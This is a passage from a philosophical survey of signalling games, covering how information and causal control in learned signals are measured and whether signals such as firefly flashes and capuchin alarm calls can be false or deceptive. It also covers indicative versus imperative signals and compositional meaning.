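We have to set the signal ourselves because the sender always sends the same signal in the same state, so watching the organism in a fixed state would show no variation. The amount of control we measure also depends on how often we set each signal. If we turned S1 on half the time, it would have 1 bit of control. Calcott and colleagues use the natural frequencies because they want to measure the control a signal actually has, not the most it could have.

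Control also runs in only one direction, since forcing Revere to give a particular warning would not change the lanterns. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) makes the same point about a closely related measure, which is not symmetric, unlike mutual information.

### Two chains and a switch

One might object that S2 isn't a signal, since nothing receives it, so Calcott and colleagues describe another network in which both channels can affect the behaviour and the organism needs both.

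S1 and S2 still copy the first cue, but each now leads to an intermediary. S2's intermediary passes the signal on only when a second cue is present, and S1's does so only when that cue is absent. The receiver turns the behaviour on if it gets an "on" signal from either chain. The organism therefore always responds correctly to the first cue, using S2 when the second cue is present and S1 when it is absent. Slime mould cells seem to have a similar arrangement, with different internal pathways guiding them in shallow and steep chemical gradients.

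Suppose the first cue is on half the time. Both channels then carry 1 bit about the behaviour, however common the second cue is. But if the second cue is present 99 per cent of the time, the organism almost always relies on S2. Average control reflects this, with 0.99 bits for S2 and 0.01 bits for S1.

In a simpler version, S1 goes straight to the receiver and only S2 depends on the second cue. The table compares the two networks, with all quantities in bits.

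| Second cue present | Carried by each channel | Both chains switched: control of S1 | Both chains switched: control of S2 | Only S2 switched: control of S1 | Only S2 switched: control of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the simpler network, S1 loses half its control as the second cue becomes more common, although nothing on its own path changes. S2 becomes a backup, so when the first cue is on and both channels deliver "on", turning one off does not change the behaviour. When the first cue is off, turning either channel on still triggers the behaviour.

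Average control can be misleading when a signal has backups. Imagine an organism that sends three copies of a signal and follows the majority. Changing only one copy never changes the behaviour, so each copy has zero control, yet together they determine the behaviour completely. To detect their influence, we would have to treat the three copies as one channel and set them all at once. Calcott and colleagues leave backups aside, but a signal that has no control on its own may still help determine what the receiver does.

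### What the correction leaves standing

If the receiver has only one channel and no other access to the state, the receiver's response to a signal is the same whether the sender chose it or somebody else set it. P(act | state, signal set) then equals P(act | signal), and the formula for average control becomes the one for mutual information between signals and acts. The two quantities are equal at every stage of urn learning, so Skyrms's figures for these games are correct. After the first win, for example, both are about 0.02 bits.

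Skyrms's claim that information about acts is "entirely analogous" to information about states needs correcting. Calcott and colleagues accept that a signal can represent a state merely by correlating with it. But to explain an organism's response, a signal has to cause the act. The next table shows how these quantities can differ in a two-state game with equally likely states.

| Signal | Information about the state | Information about the act | Control over the act | Success rate |
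|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, once the players have a signalling system | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| S2, a copy that nobody receives | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| S1, if the receiver always does act 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | ½ |
| S1, if the sender starts signalling at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | ½ |

In the last row, the signals no longer carry information about the state, but they still determine what the receiver does because he follows the code he has learned. Once he has this habit, his act on a given occasion depends only on the habit and the signal. The information that signals carried about the state in the past helps explain why he acquired the habit, since it made his responses successful.

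Control doesn't guarantee success either. In the earlier example, where players learned from random rewards and succeeded only 42.5 per cent of the time, the signals have about 0.07 bits of control over the acts, yet the receiver would do better to ignore them.

Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate also have to distinguish information from influence. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. They proposed measuring influence by changing the message. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, tested a pair of neural networks in a similar way. The first network receives examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sends eight symbols to the second, which has to apply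 the rule to a new grid without the examples. After the first network had learned from reward alone, the second got 81 per cent of cells right on a test set of two-step rules. This fell to 36 per cent when Capone gave it a message from a different episode, so the symbols were affecting what it did.

### Which signal drives the creation of information?

If the organism with channels S1 and S2 evolved its code, selection created the information in both. But only S1 affects the behaviour, so only S1 can explain why organisms with this code did better than others. Calcott and colleagues describe this using the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of it. There was selection for the heart's pumping, because it benefits animals, but only selection of the thumping sound that pumping makes. Similarly, there was selection for the signal on S1 but only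 selection of the signal on S2.

They conclude that selection may leave information in many channels, but can't create any unless at least one signal affects acts. If signals cost nothing, payoffs depend only on states and acts. So if no signal affects an act, a sender who distinguishes the states does no better than one who doesn't, and selection doesn't favour her.

We can check this for learning by adding an S2 to the two-state urn game. If S1 reaches the receiver, both channels approach 1 bit of information about the state. Disconnecting S2 doesn't affect S1. But if we disconnect S1 before learning starts, the receiver draws every act from a single urn. The sender's urns then develop as they would with random rewards, and both channels end up with only about 0.15 bits on average. Most of the information in S2 therefore depends on S1's connection to the receiver, even though S2 itself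 isn't connected to the receiver. So Calcott and colleagues' requirement holds for a reliable code, though chance alone can supply a little information.

Skyrms's measure is still useful for channels that have no effect yet, because evolution may connect them later. Calcott (2014), in *The Creation and Reuse of Information in Gene Regulatory Networks*, applies the idea of signalling to genes that regulate one another. Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, so we can treat the proteins as signals and the activity of the regulated genes as acts. Calcott uses examples from evolutionary developmental biology to show that information can arise in such networks and that reusing it can rapidly change an organism's traits.

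To see how reuse could work, imagine a fly with a protein that helps to shape the wing and is present only along the wing's front edge. The protein carries information about where a cell is but has no control over a pigment gene that doesn't respond to it. If a mutation makes the gene respond, the fly may develop a coloured front edge in a single step. The protein's control over pigment rises from zero, while its information about position stays the same. That information already existed because of earlier selection for the wing's shape.

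## Can a signal with learned content be false?

Female fireflies of the genus Photuris sometimes copy the mating flash of another genus, Photinus, and eat the males that approach. Biologists call this deception. They take the flash to mean "a Photinus female is ready to mate", which is false when a predator sends it. But if a signal means whatever it correlates with, the flash means "mate or predator" and is true in both cases. Likewise, a false alarm call that scares rivals away from food would mean "there is a predator, or I want your food".

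Skyrms and Barrett reject this result because the same reasoning would make human lies true. They also cannot dismiss such cases as rare mistakes, since in some species most alarm calls are false. Fallis and Lewis describe the same puzzle from the receiver's side in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. An animal that responds to a mimic has learned only that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, which is true, so it is hard to see how the signal misled it.

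As Birch points out, signals can't be false under Skyrms's definition of propositional content, because a signal excludes a state only if the sender never uses it in that state. For example, vervet monkeys occasionally give their leopard call for a cheetah. Under this definition the call isn't false, because it doesn't exclude cheetahs.

One could relax the definition to let a signal exclude any state whose probability it lowers to 1 per cent or less. Birch follows Dretske in thinking the drawbacks too great. Suppose A makes B 99 per cent probable, and B makes C 99 per cent probable. A may then make C only about 98 per cent probable, so A would mean B and B would mean C, but A would not mean C. For similar reasons, a signal could mean each of two things without meaning both together.

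### Moving probabilities the wrong way

For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. He calls this deception when it happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

He illustrates the definition with a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. The three states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

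| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3. The receiver responds to A with act 3 and to B with act 2. In state 1, A raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, so it contains misinformation. The sender gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the receiver knew the state, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. The same happens in state 2. Skyrms calls this universal deception and argues that it refutes Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

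Godfrey-Smith replies that A means "state 1 or state 2", which is true. The sender withholds information without saying anything false. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) similarly argues that these signals only leave the receiver less well informed than he could be. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading.

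The receiver in this game is better off with the signals. His average payoff with them is 8.7, but without them he could do no better than 6.7, by always doing act 2. Martínez also finds cases of perfectly cooperative signalling that Skyrms's definition counts as deceptive.

The definition also has trouble with fireflies. Suppose that out of every 100 females a Photinus male meets, 8 are Photinus females ready to mate and 2 are hungry Photuris. The other 90 are uninterested females of either genus, which don't flash. A flash then raises the probability of a mate from 0.08 to 0.8 and the probability of a predator from 0.02 to 0.2. Both increase tenfold, so both have an entry of 3.32 in the flash's content vector, Skyrms's list of how the signal changes each state's probability. A predator's flash contains misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate. But an honest female's flash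 also raises the probability of a predator, so it contains misinformation too.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, raises a related problem. If mates and predators send the same signal, it gives males no reason to think the sender is one rather than the other. The essay asks whether the predator's flash is still deceptive once males have taken this into account. Skyrms can answer that only the predator gains at the male's expense, but this difference in payoffs doesn't make her signal false.

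Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring a signal's distance from the truth as −log₂ of the probability of the actual state given the signal. An honest flash is then 0.32 bits from the truth and a predator's flash is 2.32 bits from it. The measure correctly puts the honest flash closer to the truth, but only because most flashes are honest, and the order would reverse if predators sent most of them. Skyrms and Barrett hold that "wolf" would still mean wolf if false cries became more common than they are in the fable. If so, content has to depend on something other than how often each state accompanies the signal.

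### What would the signal mean in an honest population?

Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. If the population is at one, we use that one. If it isn't but could reach one or more, we use the one closest to its present strategies. If the game has none, we look for the smallest change to its payoffs that would create one.

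On Birch's account, a signal can be false because it can exclude a state at the nearest separating equilibrium even though some senders actually use it in that state. The account also avoids the claim, made by some theories of content, that every false signal is a malfunction, since a sender who profits by misleading others may be functioning properly.

Birch tests his proposal on the Philip Sidney game, devised by the biologist John Maynard Smith. According to legend, Sidney was dying on a battlefield when he gave his water to another wounded soldier. In the game, the sender is either needy or healthy, and a donor decides whether to give her water. Signaling reduces the sender's fitness, and donating reduces the donor's. The players are relatives, so each has a partial interest in the other's welfare.

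Suppose water is worth 0.8 to a needy sender and 0.4 to a healthy one. A donor loses 0.3 by giving water away, a sender loses 0.15 by signalling, and each player counts the other's gains and losses at half their value. If donors always responded to the signal, a healthy sender who used it would gain 0.4 from the water, lose 0.15 by signalling and count the donor's loss as another 0.15. Her net gain would be 0.1, so an honest code would not last.

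If a quarter of senders are needy, the game has a different equilibrium:

- Needy senders always signal.
- Healthy senders signal a third of the time.
- Donors give water after 60 per cent of signals, and never without one.

Healthy senders then do equally well whether or not they signal, and a donor who receives a signal does equally well whether or not he donates. Half of all signals come from healthy senders, so a signal raises the probability of need from 1/4 to 1/2. But it rules out neither state, so on Skyrms's definition it has no propositional content.

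Raising the cost of the signal from 0.15 to 0.25 would remove the healthy senders' reason to use it, creating a separating equilibrium in which only needy senders signal. The opposite code, in which only healthy senders signal, is much further away, since the cost of donating would have to rise from 0.3 to 1.1 just to make it worthwhile for senders. On Birch's proposal, the signal therefore already means "I am needy" at a cost of 0.15, and it is false whenever a healthy sender uses it.

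The proposal is harder to apply to the fireflies. Their game has four states (a female of either genus may be interested or not) but only two signals, a flash and no flash. There can't be a separate signal for each state unless we group some states together. If we group them as "Photinus ready to mate" and "anything else", the nearest separating equilibrium gives the flash its usual meaning, so it is false when predators send it. If we group them as "mate or predator" and "neither", the fireflies are already at a separating equilibrium and the flash is always true. Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution to it.

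### Which states keep the signal in use?

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help to maintain it from uses that depend on the first kind. Among fireflies, honest flashes from mates maintain the male's response of approaching, which predators exploit by sending flashes too. Suppose a male gains 1 by mating and loses 3 if a predator eats him. If predators send 20 per cent of flashes, he gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by approaching. If they sent more than 25 per cent, he would do better to stay away, and the signal would stop working for both mates and predators.

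Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turn this idea into a measure they call functional content. They apply it only when learning or selection is holding the players' strategies at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find each player's average payoff if the receiver did the best he could without any signals. This is the baseline.
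2. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, find how far each player's payoff exceeds the baseline.
3. If both players do better than the baseline in that state, take the smaller gain. Otherwise, enter zero.
4. Multiply each result by the probability of the state given the signal, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

Skyrms and Barrett apply this to the fireflies. The states, in order, are Photinus ready to mate, Photinus uninterested, Photuris hungry and Photuris uninterested. They assume that without a flash the male would not approach, since he wouldn't know which blade of grass to fly to. In the vectors below, 1 marks a benefit, without the weights in step 4. A flashing female benefits whether she is looking for a mate or a meal, so the vector for senders is ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩. The male benefits only from a mate, so his vector is ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩. The smaller number in each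 position gives ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩. The flash therefore means "Photinus, ready to mate", and is false when a predator sends it.

Shea and colleagues can then define deception as sending a false signal that leads the receiver to do something that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the male ignores the predator's flash, the predator has only attempted to deceive him. In Skyrms's game of universal deception, both players do better than the baseline in states 1 and 2, so the signal means "state 1 or state 2". The signal is therefore not false, and the sender doesn't deceive anyone.

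Shea and colleagues' measure of functional content works less well when signalling itself lowers the players' payoffs. In some versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game, signalling is perfectly honest but lowers payoffs so much that both players would be better off without it. No state then gives both of them more than the baseline, so by this definition the signals have no functional content. Shea and colleagues suggest that comparing the equilibrium with similar situations in which both players do worse might solve this, but they leave the question open.

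### Usage where interests agree

Skyrms and Barrett determine a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver have common interest. In their model, nature chooses a context as well as a state. Each context in which the players have common interest forms a smaller signalling game, and Skyrms and Barrett use an equilibrium of that game to determine the content. "Wolf" gets its meaning from people who want to warn each other, and a boy who cries wolf for fun uses it with that meaning.

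A receiver doesn't always know the context of a signal. A customer who knows he is listening to a car salesman can ignore the sales pitch. But a male firefly can't tell who is flashing, so a predator can exploit a signal that gets its meaning from Photinus females.

Skyrms and Barrett say that propositional content "crystallizes out" of signalling in this way. Once senders start using a signal in other contexts, the information it carries changes, but its content can stay the same.

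In the firefly case, this account doesn't settle whether the predator's flash is false. In the context that fixes the meaning of the flash, every female is a Photinus. The flash distinguishes females that are ready to mate from those that aren't, but not from predators, because no predators are present. The predator's flash counts as false only because we describe the remaining state as "Photinus, ready to mate". If we described it as "female, ready for a male to approach", the predator's flash would be true.

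Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, objects that a signal can't be false on this account when the players have reached an equilibrium and have common interest. He sees no reason why common interest should prevent error. Skyrms and Barrett allow for occasional mistakes near an equilibrium, but some mistakes are permanent. If a sender in the two-state game misperceives the state one time in ten, Skyrms and Barrett would have to decide that 90 per cent accuracy is close enough to a separating equilibrium to count her mistaken signals as false.

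Functional content handles this case without any such decision. If she sends A by mistake in state 2, the receiver does act 1 and gets nothing, which is below the baseline of ½. A therefore means "state 1", and the signal she sent is false.

### Partial pooling divides the proposals

All three repairs give the same results for signals in a perfect signalling system. Their results can differ for partial pooling, in which the sender distinguishes some states but not others, even though the players have common interest.

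Skyrms and Barrett give an example with three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3, she uses signal 3 99 per cent of the time and signal 2 the rest of the time. After signal 1, the receiver does act 1 99 per cent of the time and act 2 the rest of the time. After signal 2 or signal 3, he always does act 3.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
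| Sender uses it in | States 1 and 2 | State 3, rarely | State 3, usually |
| Content for Birch | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| Content for Shea and colleagues | State 1 | State 3 | State 3 |
| Content for Skyrms and Barrett | State 1 or state 2 | State 3 | State 3 |

The nearest separating equilibrium is the one in which each signal's number matches its state. To reach it, the players mainly have to change how they use signal 2, which they rarely use. So on Birch's proposal, signal 2 means "state 2", although the sender uses it only in state 3. Every use of it would be false, even though the receiver does the right act every time.

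The result is the same if we replace 99 and 1 per cent with 51 and 49. The nearest separating equilibrium is then about 2.23 units away in ordinary geometric distance between strategies, and the next nearest is about 2.24, so a tiny difference determines what signal 2 means. Birch could reply that there are several reasonable ways to measure nearness and that a signal has no definite content when they give different results. For instance, if nearness depends on how soon learning would reach an equilibrium, players who have settled on partial pooling may not be near any separating equilibrium. This reply would avoid the strange result, but a signal that always works would then have no definite meaning.

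Skyrms and Barrett say that they agree with Shea and colleagues about partial pooling, but this is true only for some receivers. Without signals, the receiver would succeed a third of the time, so the baseline is 1/3. Let y be the probability that he does act 1 after signal 1. The players then succeed with probability y in state 1 and 1 − y in state 2. Both are above the baseline only if y is between 1/3 and 2/3, in which case the functional content is

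⟨3y − 1, 2 − 3y, 0⟩.

In the urn-learning run that Barrett printed, the receiver did one act after the ambiguous signal about 62 per cent of the time. This gives the signal a functional content of about ⟨0.86, 0.14, 0⟩, or "state 1 or state 2". If the receiver had done that act 70 per cent of the time, the signal would have meant only "state 1" and been false in half of its uses. Urn learning leaves this proportion to chance, so whether the sender's signal was true would also depend on chance.

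One could defend this result by saying that a receiver who nearly always does act 1 after signal 1 treats it as a sign of state 1, and that calling the signal false in state 2 explains why he fails. But the sender has never distinguished the two states, and it seems odd that a slight shift in the receiver's habits could make some of her statements false.

Shea and colleagues describe another game in which a signal's content depends on a small difference in payoff. It has three states but only two signals, and the best available code uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2. The receiver's response to that signal has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is also 4, so the signal means only "state 1". If the payoff in state 2 were 5, the functional content would be ⟨0.75, 0.25, 0⟩ and the signal would be true in both states, even though neither player would behave differently.

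Skyrms and Barrett's proposal gives the most natural result for partial pooling because it bases a signal's content directly on what the sender does when no one has a reason to mislead.

### Learning to lie

Skyrms and Barrett model the behaviour of tufted capuchin monkeys to show how false signals could arise through learning. These monkeys bark at threats from the air and use calls called peeps and hiccups for threats on the ground. Two or more hiccups in quick succession signal urgent danger. In experiments by Brandon Wheeler, researchers put pieces of banana on platforms, and some monkeys gave urgent alarm calls when there was no predator. Nearly all of these callers were subordinate monkeys trying to get food from a more dominant one. The calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 per cent of the time, and when they fled, the caller got more food about 70 per cent of the time.

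The model has two stages of a million plays each. The first is the ordinary two-state urn game, in which the states are "predator" and "no predator" and the receiver either flees or stays. The players' success rate was above 80 per cent in 99.7 per cent of runs.

In the second stage, the players keep what they have learned, but the sender gains a new part that can override her usual signal, which Skyrms and Barrett call the executive sender. It has one urn for "business as usual" and another for "safe chance to deceive", each starting with one "lie" ball and one "no lie" ball. A safe chance occurs in half of the rounds without a predator, or a quarter of all rounds. If the executive sender draws "no lie", it sends the signal that has come to represent the actual state. If it draws "lie", it sends the one that has come to represent a predator.

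The table shows which combinations earn rewards in the second stage.

| Situation | Share of rounds | Receiver's act | Balls for each part of the sender | Balls for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1/2 | Flees | 1 | 1 |
| No predator, business as usual | 1/4 | Stays | 1 | 1 |
| No predator, safe chance | 1/4 | Flees | 2 | 0 |
| No predator, safe chance | 1/4 | Stays | 0 | 1 |

When the executive sender had a safe chance to lie, its success rate at lying was 0.896. It rarely lied at other times. In 96.8 per cent of runs, the receiver's overall success rate was just under 75 per cent. This is nearly the best possible, because a quarter of rounds offer the sender a safe chance to lie and it misleads the receiver in most of them. When Skyrms and Barrett rewarded a successful lie with only one ball, the sender's success rate at lying rose slightly, to 0.923.

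Suppose the players have a perfect code and then the sender starts to lie at every safe chance. She gives the alarm call in every round with a predator, which is half of all rounds, and in another quarter of rounds when there is none, so a third of her calls are false. The probability of a predator given the call falls from 1 to 2/3, and the quantity of information in the call falls from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. By Skyrms's original definition, the call also loses all its propositional content, because it no longer excludes either state. On Skyrms and Barrett's later account, it still means "predator", since the players use it only for predators when their interests agree.

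The receiver keeps fleeing because most calls are still true. Skyrms and Barrett find that if chances to lie become much more common than one round in four, the lies eventually undermine the signals' meanings. In the extreme case, if every round without a predator offered a safe chance to lie, a sender who always took it would give the alarm call in every round, and the call would carry no information. But if chances to lie are too rare, the executive sender is less likely to learn to tell the two contexts apart.

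The executive sender learns less than Skyrms and Barrett say. They say it learns what the signals have come to mean, but a "lie" ball automatically selects whichever signal has come to represent a predator, so the sender only has to learn when to use that signal. The players also settle on an honest code before anyone can lie, so the model shows how learners can come to exploit an established meaning, but not whether that meaning would have become established if some senders had lied from the start.

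### Does learning alone fix the content?

Each repair makes content depend on something besides what the players have learned. For Birch, content depends on the nearest separating equilibrium, which learning helps determine but which the players may never reach. In the Philip Sidney game, the signal means "needy" because of what senders would do if signalling reduced their fitness more, and no sender or donor needs to have experienced that.

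Skyrms and Barrett give learning a larger role, since the content depends on how the players actually use the signal. But payoffs determine where the players have common interest. If the players have no common interest, Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal assigns no meaning to the signal.

Functional content is the most closely connected to reinforcement, because it depends on the rewards that maintain the players' habits. In the capuchin model, the receiver earns a ball for fleeing only when there is a predator. Apart from the ball he started with, every ball that makes him flee came from a true alarm. This learning history alone is a good reason to say that the call means "predator". Shea and colleagues don't require this history. They ask instead what maintains a signal now, which has the advantage of allowing its meaning to change.

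But their definition also depends on the baseline, and the players may never have played without signals. In the capuchin model, a receiver without signals would do equally well by always fleeing or never fleeing, but the sender would average 1 ball per round if he always fled and only 0.25 if he never did. A true alarm earns her 1 ball, which is above the second baseline but not the first. So the call means "predator" if we suppose that he would never flee, but has no functional content if he would always flee. Shea and colleagues leave ties of this kind unresolved.

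We could drop the baseline and consider only the states in which the receiver earned his balls. The capuchins' call would then mean "predator", and the ambiguous signal in partial pooling would mean "state 1 or state 2" whatever the receiver's proportions. But urn players also earn some balls through lucky early successes that don't fit their eventual code. We would have to decide how many of these balls to ignore, much as Skyrms and Barrett have to decide how close to an equilibrium is close enough.

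All three proposals also need a list of states. Artiga argues that if the theorist chooses the list, content depends partly on the theorist. If something more objective determines it, such as which differences affect the receiver's survival, then that principle already explains much of what a theory of meaning should explain. In the urn model, the sender's urns provide a list before learning starts. If she has separate urns for leopards and cheetahs but uses the same call for both, we can ask whether the call is false when she sees a cheetah. If she has a single urn for both, the model has no separate cheetah state in which the call could be false, whatever she learns.

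## Is the content of a learned signal a proposition in the full sense?

For Skyrms, a signal that rules out some states expresses a proposition. But unlike an ordinary sentence, a signal in the two-state game has no mood to distinguish a report from an order, and no parts that speakers can recombine to say something new.

### "State 1 obtains" or "do act 1"?

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) compares "The door is closed" with "Close the door". Both are about the door being closed, but the indicative reports that it is closed and the imperative tells somebody to close it. English marks the difference by dropping the subject of the imperative.

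Nothing marks a signal in the two-state game as an assertion or a command. If the players use signal A for state 1, the receiver always responds with act 1, so A carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act. We can translate it as "state 1 obtains" or as "do act 1", and nothing either player does favours one translation over the other. Lewis noticed this and called such signals neutral. Michael Franke, in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), says they seem to be hybrids of assertion and command.

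Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some simple signs both direct and describe. She illustrates the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the list was an inventory, the mistake is in the list. Millikan names signs that do both after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, directs her chicks to come and eat. It also describes the situation, because it works only if there is food where she is calling.

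Millikan denies that the hen's call is just a report added to an order. An animal that received the pure report "there is food over there" would have to combine it with a desire to eat and conclude that it should go. A pure order would be useless to an animal that couldn't combine it with facts. The hen's call needs no such reasoning, because it leads straight to action. On this view, purely descriptive and purely directive signs are more advanced than signs that are both. The urn model fits her account well, since the receiver draws an act directly from the urn for the signal.

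Others doubt that the pushmi-pullyu category is so useful. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories like Millikan's, which base content on biological function, would make every representation both descriptive and directive, so the label would no longer pick out the simple ones. Ward (2026) thinks we should attribute directive content more sparingly, only to states that help explain how a system achieves an outcome in varying conditions and that aren't tied to any particular behaviour. The hen's call might pass this test, because chicks reach her by different routes, but signal A probably wouldn't, because it only triggers act 1.

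Skyrms represents the directive side of a signal by its content vector for acts, which Godfrey-Smith would replace with an instruction such as "do X!". Godfrey-Smith seems right that the vector is pointless for the receiver, although an eavesdropper could use it to predict what the receiver will do. But an order differs from a prediction, because a receiver who does act 2 after an order to do act 1 has disobeyed the order without making it false. By Skyrms's strict definition, a signal excludes an act only if the receiver never does it after that signal, so no receiver could disobey a signal. The definition rules out false signals in the same way.

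### Games that separate the two readings

William Harms, who developed Millikan's theory using game theory, says that signals in these games have "primitive content". They both track a state and motivate a response, and he doubts that we can translate them into human sentences, which usually do only one of these. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger (2007) starts from Harms's account and asks how the two functions might become separate.

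Huttegger develops Lewis's suggestion that indicative and imperative signals differ in which player has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the receiver must work out what to do, and imperative if the sender works it out and the receiver simply acts. Vervet monkeys that hear the snake call stand up and look around, so they still have to decide what to do, whereas the leopard call usually sends them up a tree at once. Huttegger counts any processing of information as deliberation, even in a cell.

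In Huttegger's game, the players choose whether to deliberate as well as what to send or do. They succeed in state 1 only if the sender alone deliberates and the receiver does act 1. They succeed in state 2 only if the receiver alone deliberates and does act 2. Each player has 16 strategies. Of the 54 equilibria in which each player follows one fixed strategy, only two are strict. Huttegger's simulated populations always reached one of these two. In both, the signal for state 1 is imperative and the signal for state 2 is indicative.

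He also tried a more forgiving version, where the players get half the payoff when the act is right but the wrong player deliberates. About 80 per cent of populations still reached the ideal arrangement. In the rest, the same player deliberated in both states, so by Lewis's criterion the signals were either both indicative or both imperative.

Chen reports two objections. Kevin Zollman points out that Huttegger's signals still carry full information about both the state and the act, whereas one would expect a report to carry information about the state and an order to carry information about the act. Franke objects that linguists don't identify an imperative by checking who deliberated. Chen notes that this second objection has less force against an account also meant to cover animals.

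Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers who must take different actions. Suppose a lookout is helping two hunters. If the wind is from the north, hunter 1 should drive the deer and hunter 2 should wait. If it is from the south, they should swap roles. The table shows two codes that always succeed, with the information in A averaged over both hunters.

| | Same signal to both hunters | Different signal to each hunter |
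|---|---|---|
| North wind | A to both | A to hunter 1, B to hunter 2 |
| South wind | B to both | B to hunter 1, A to hunter 2 |
| Hunter 1 | Drives after A, waits after B | Drives after A, waits after B |
| Hunter 2 | Waits after A, drives after B | Drives after A, waits after B |
| Information in A about the wind | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in A about the act | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Natural translation of A | "The wind is from the north" | "Drive the deer" |

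Godfrey-Smith's two kinds of content differ here, and the difference shows up in Skyrms's measure. Hunter 1 couldn't detect it, because under either code he hears A when the wind is from the north and responds by driving the deer. For him, A carries 1 bit about the wind and 1 bit about the act. Whether A is a report or an order depends on how the lookout and the other hunter use it, so the signal can have a mood even if no one understands that mood.

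Zollman's codes also contain only reports or only orders, whereas a language has both. Chen gets both by using signals with two parts. The state has three features, each with two possible values. The sender sees the first two, and the receiver sees the third. The first feature determines whether the right act depends on the second feature alone or on whether the second and third match. Each case occurs half the time. In the codes that interest Chen, one part of the signal reports the second feature. The other part indicates whether the receiver can act on that report alone or must also take account of the third feature. Chen interprets this part as a marker of mood.

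The sender has to distinguish four combinations of features with four two-part signals, so there are 24 perfect codes. In eight of them, each part of the signal tracks one feature. Chen's urn players reached one of these eight in about a third of the runs that ended in a perfect code, as one would expect if no code has an advantage. Chen accepts that we could equally well treat the marker as a report of the first feature, which would make every signal indicative. That reading seems simpler, because the receiver uses the marker exactly like any other information about the state.

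### Signals with parts

A combination of two signals need not get its meaning from them. LaCroix's example is putty-nosed monkeys, which have one call for eagles and another for leopards but use the two together when they are to move to a new place. Huttegger describes a more promising case, in which Brutus, the alpha male of a chimpanzee group in the Taï forest, drummed on one tree and then another to show which way the group should go. When he drummed twice on the same tree, the group rested for about an hour. Drumming twice on one tree and then once on another meant a rest followed by a move in the direction indicated.

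A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Brutus's drumming looks compositional, but his group would behave the same way if they had learned the combination as a third, separate signal.

The standard model of such signals has four equally likely states and two senders with two signals each. Skyrms points out that a single sender who sends two signals in order would do just as well. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, by David Freeborn, illustrates the model with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender says "dress" or "suit", and the other says "red" or "blue". With the states in that order, the content vectors are

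"dress": ⟨1, 1, −∞, −∞⟩

"red": ⟨1, −∞, 1, −∞⟩

"red" and "dress" together: ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩.

The entries for the parts add up to the entries for the whole, because knowing the garment does not change the probability of either colour. Skyrms concludes that the information in a complex signal is a function of the information in its parts.

Even a perfect code need not divide the states so naturally. As in Chen's game, there are 24 ways to assign four pairs of signals to four states, and only eight use one part for the garment and the other for the colour. In the other 16, one part distinguishes "red dress or blue suit" from "blue dress or red suit". The payoffs treat the four states alike, so ordinary urn players are equally likely to reach any of the 24. The model has no features such as colour until we describe the states in words.

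### Does the receiver understand the parts?

LaCroix argues that Skyrms's conclusion is true only for the sender. Suppose the players have a perfect code, and then the second sender forgets the word "red" and uses the French word "rouge" instead. Her signals still correspond to the same states, so the content vectors for states don't change. But the receiver has one urn for each pair of signals. He has never received "rouge dress", so he sets up a new urn for it with one ball for each act.

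His response to "rouge dress" is therefore completely random, even though he has heard "dress" thousands of times. Somebody who understood "dress" by itself would know that the professor wasn't wearing a suit. The table compares the two listeners. It uses vectors for acts and gives each act a starting probability of ¼, as LaCroix does.

| | Standard receiver | Receiver who understands the parts |
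|---|---|---|
| "Blue dress" | ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩ | ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩ |
| "Rouge dress" | ⟨0, 0, 0, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 1, −∞, −∞⟩ |
| "Rouge suit" | ⟨0, 0, 0, 0⟩ | ⟨−∞, −∞, 1, 1⟩ |
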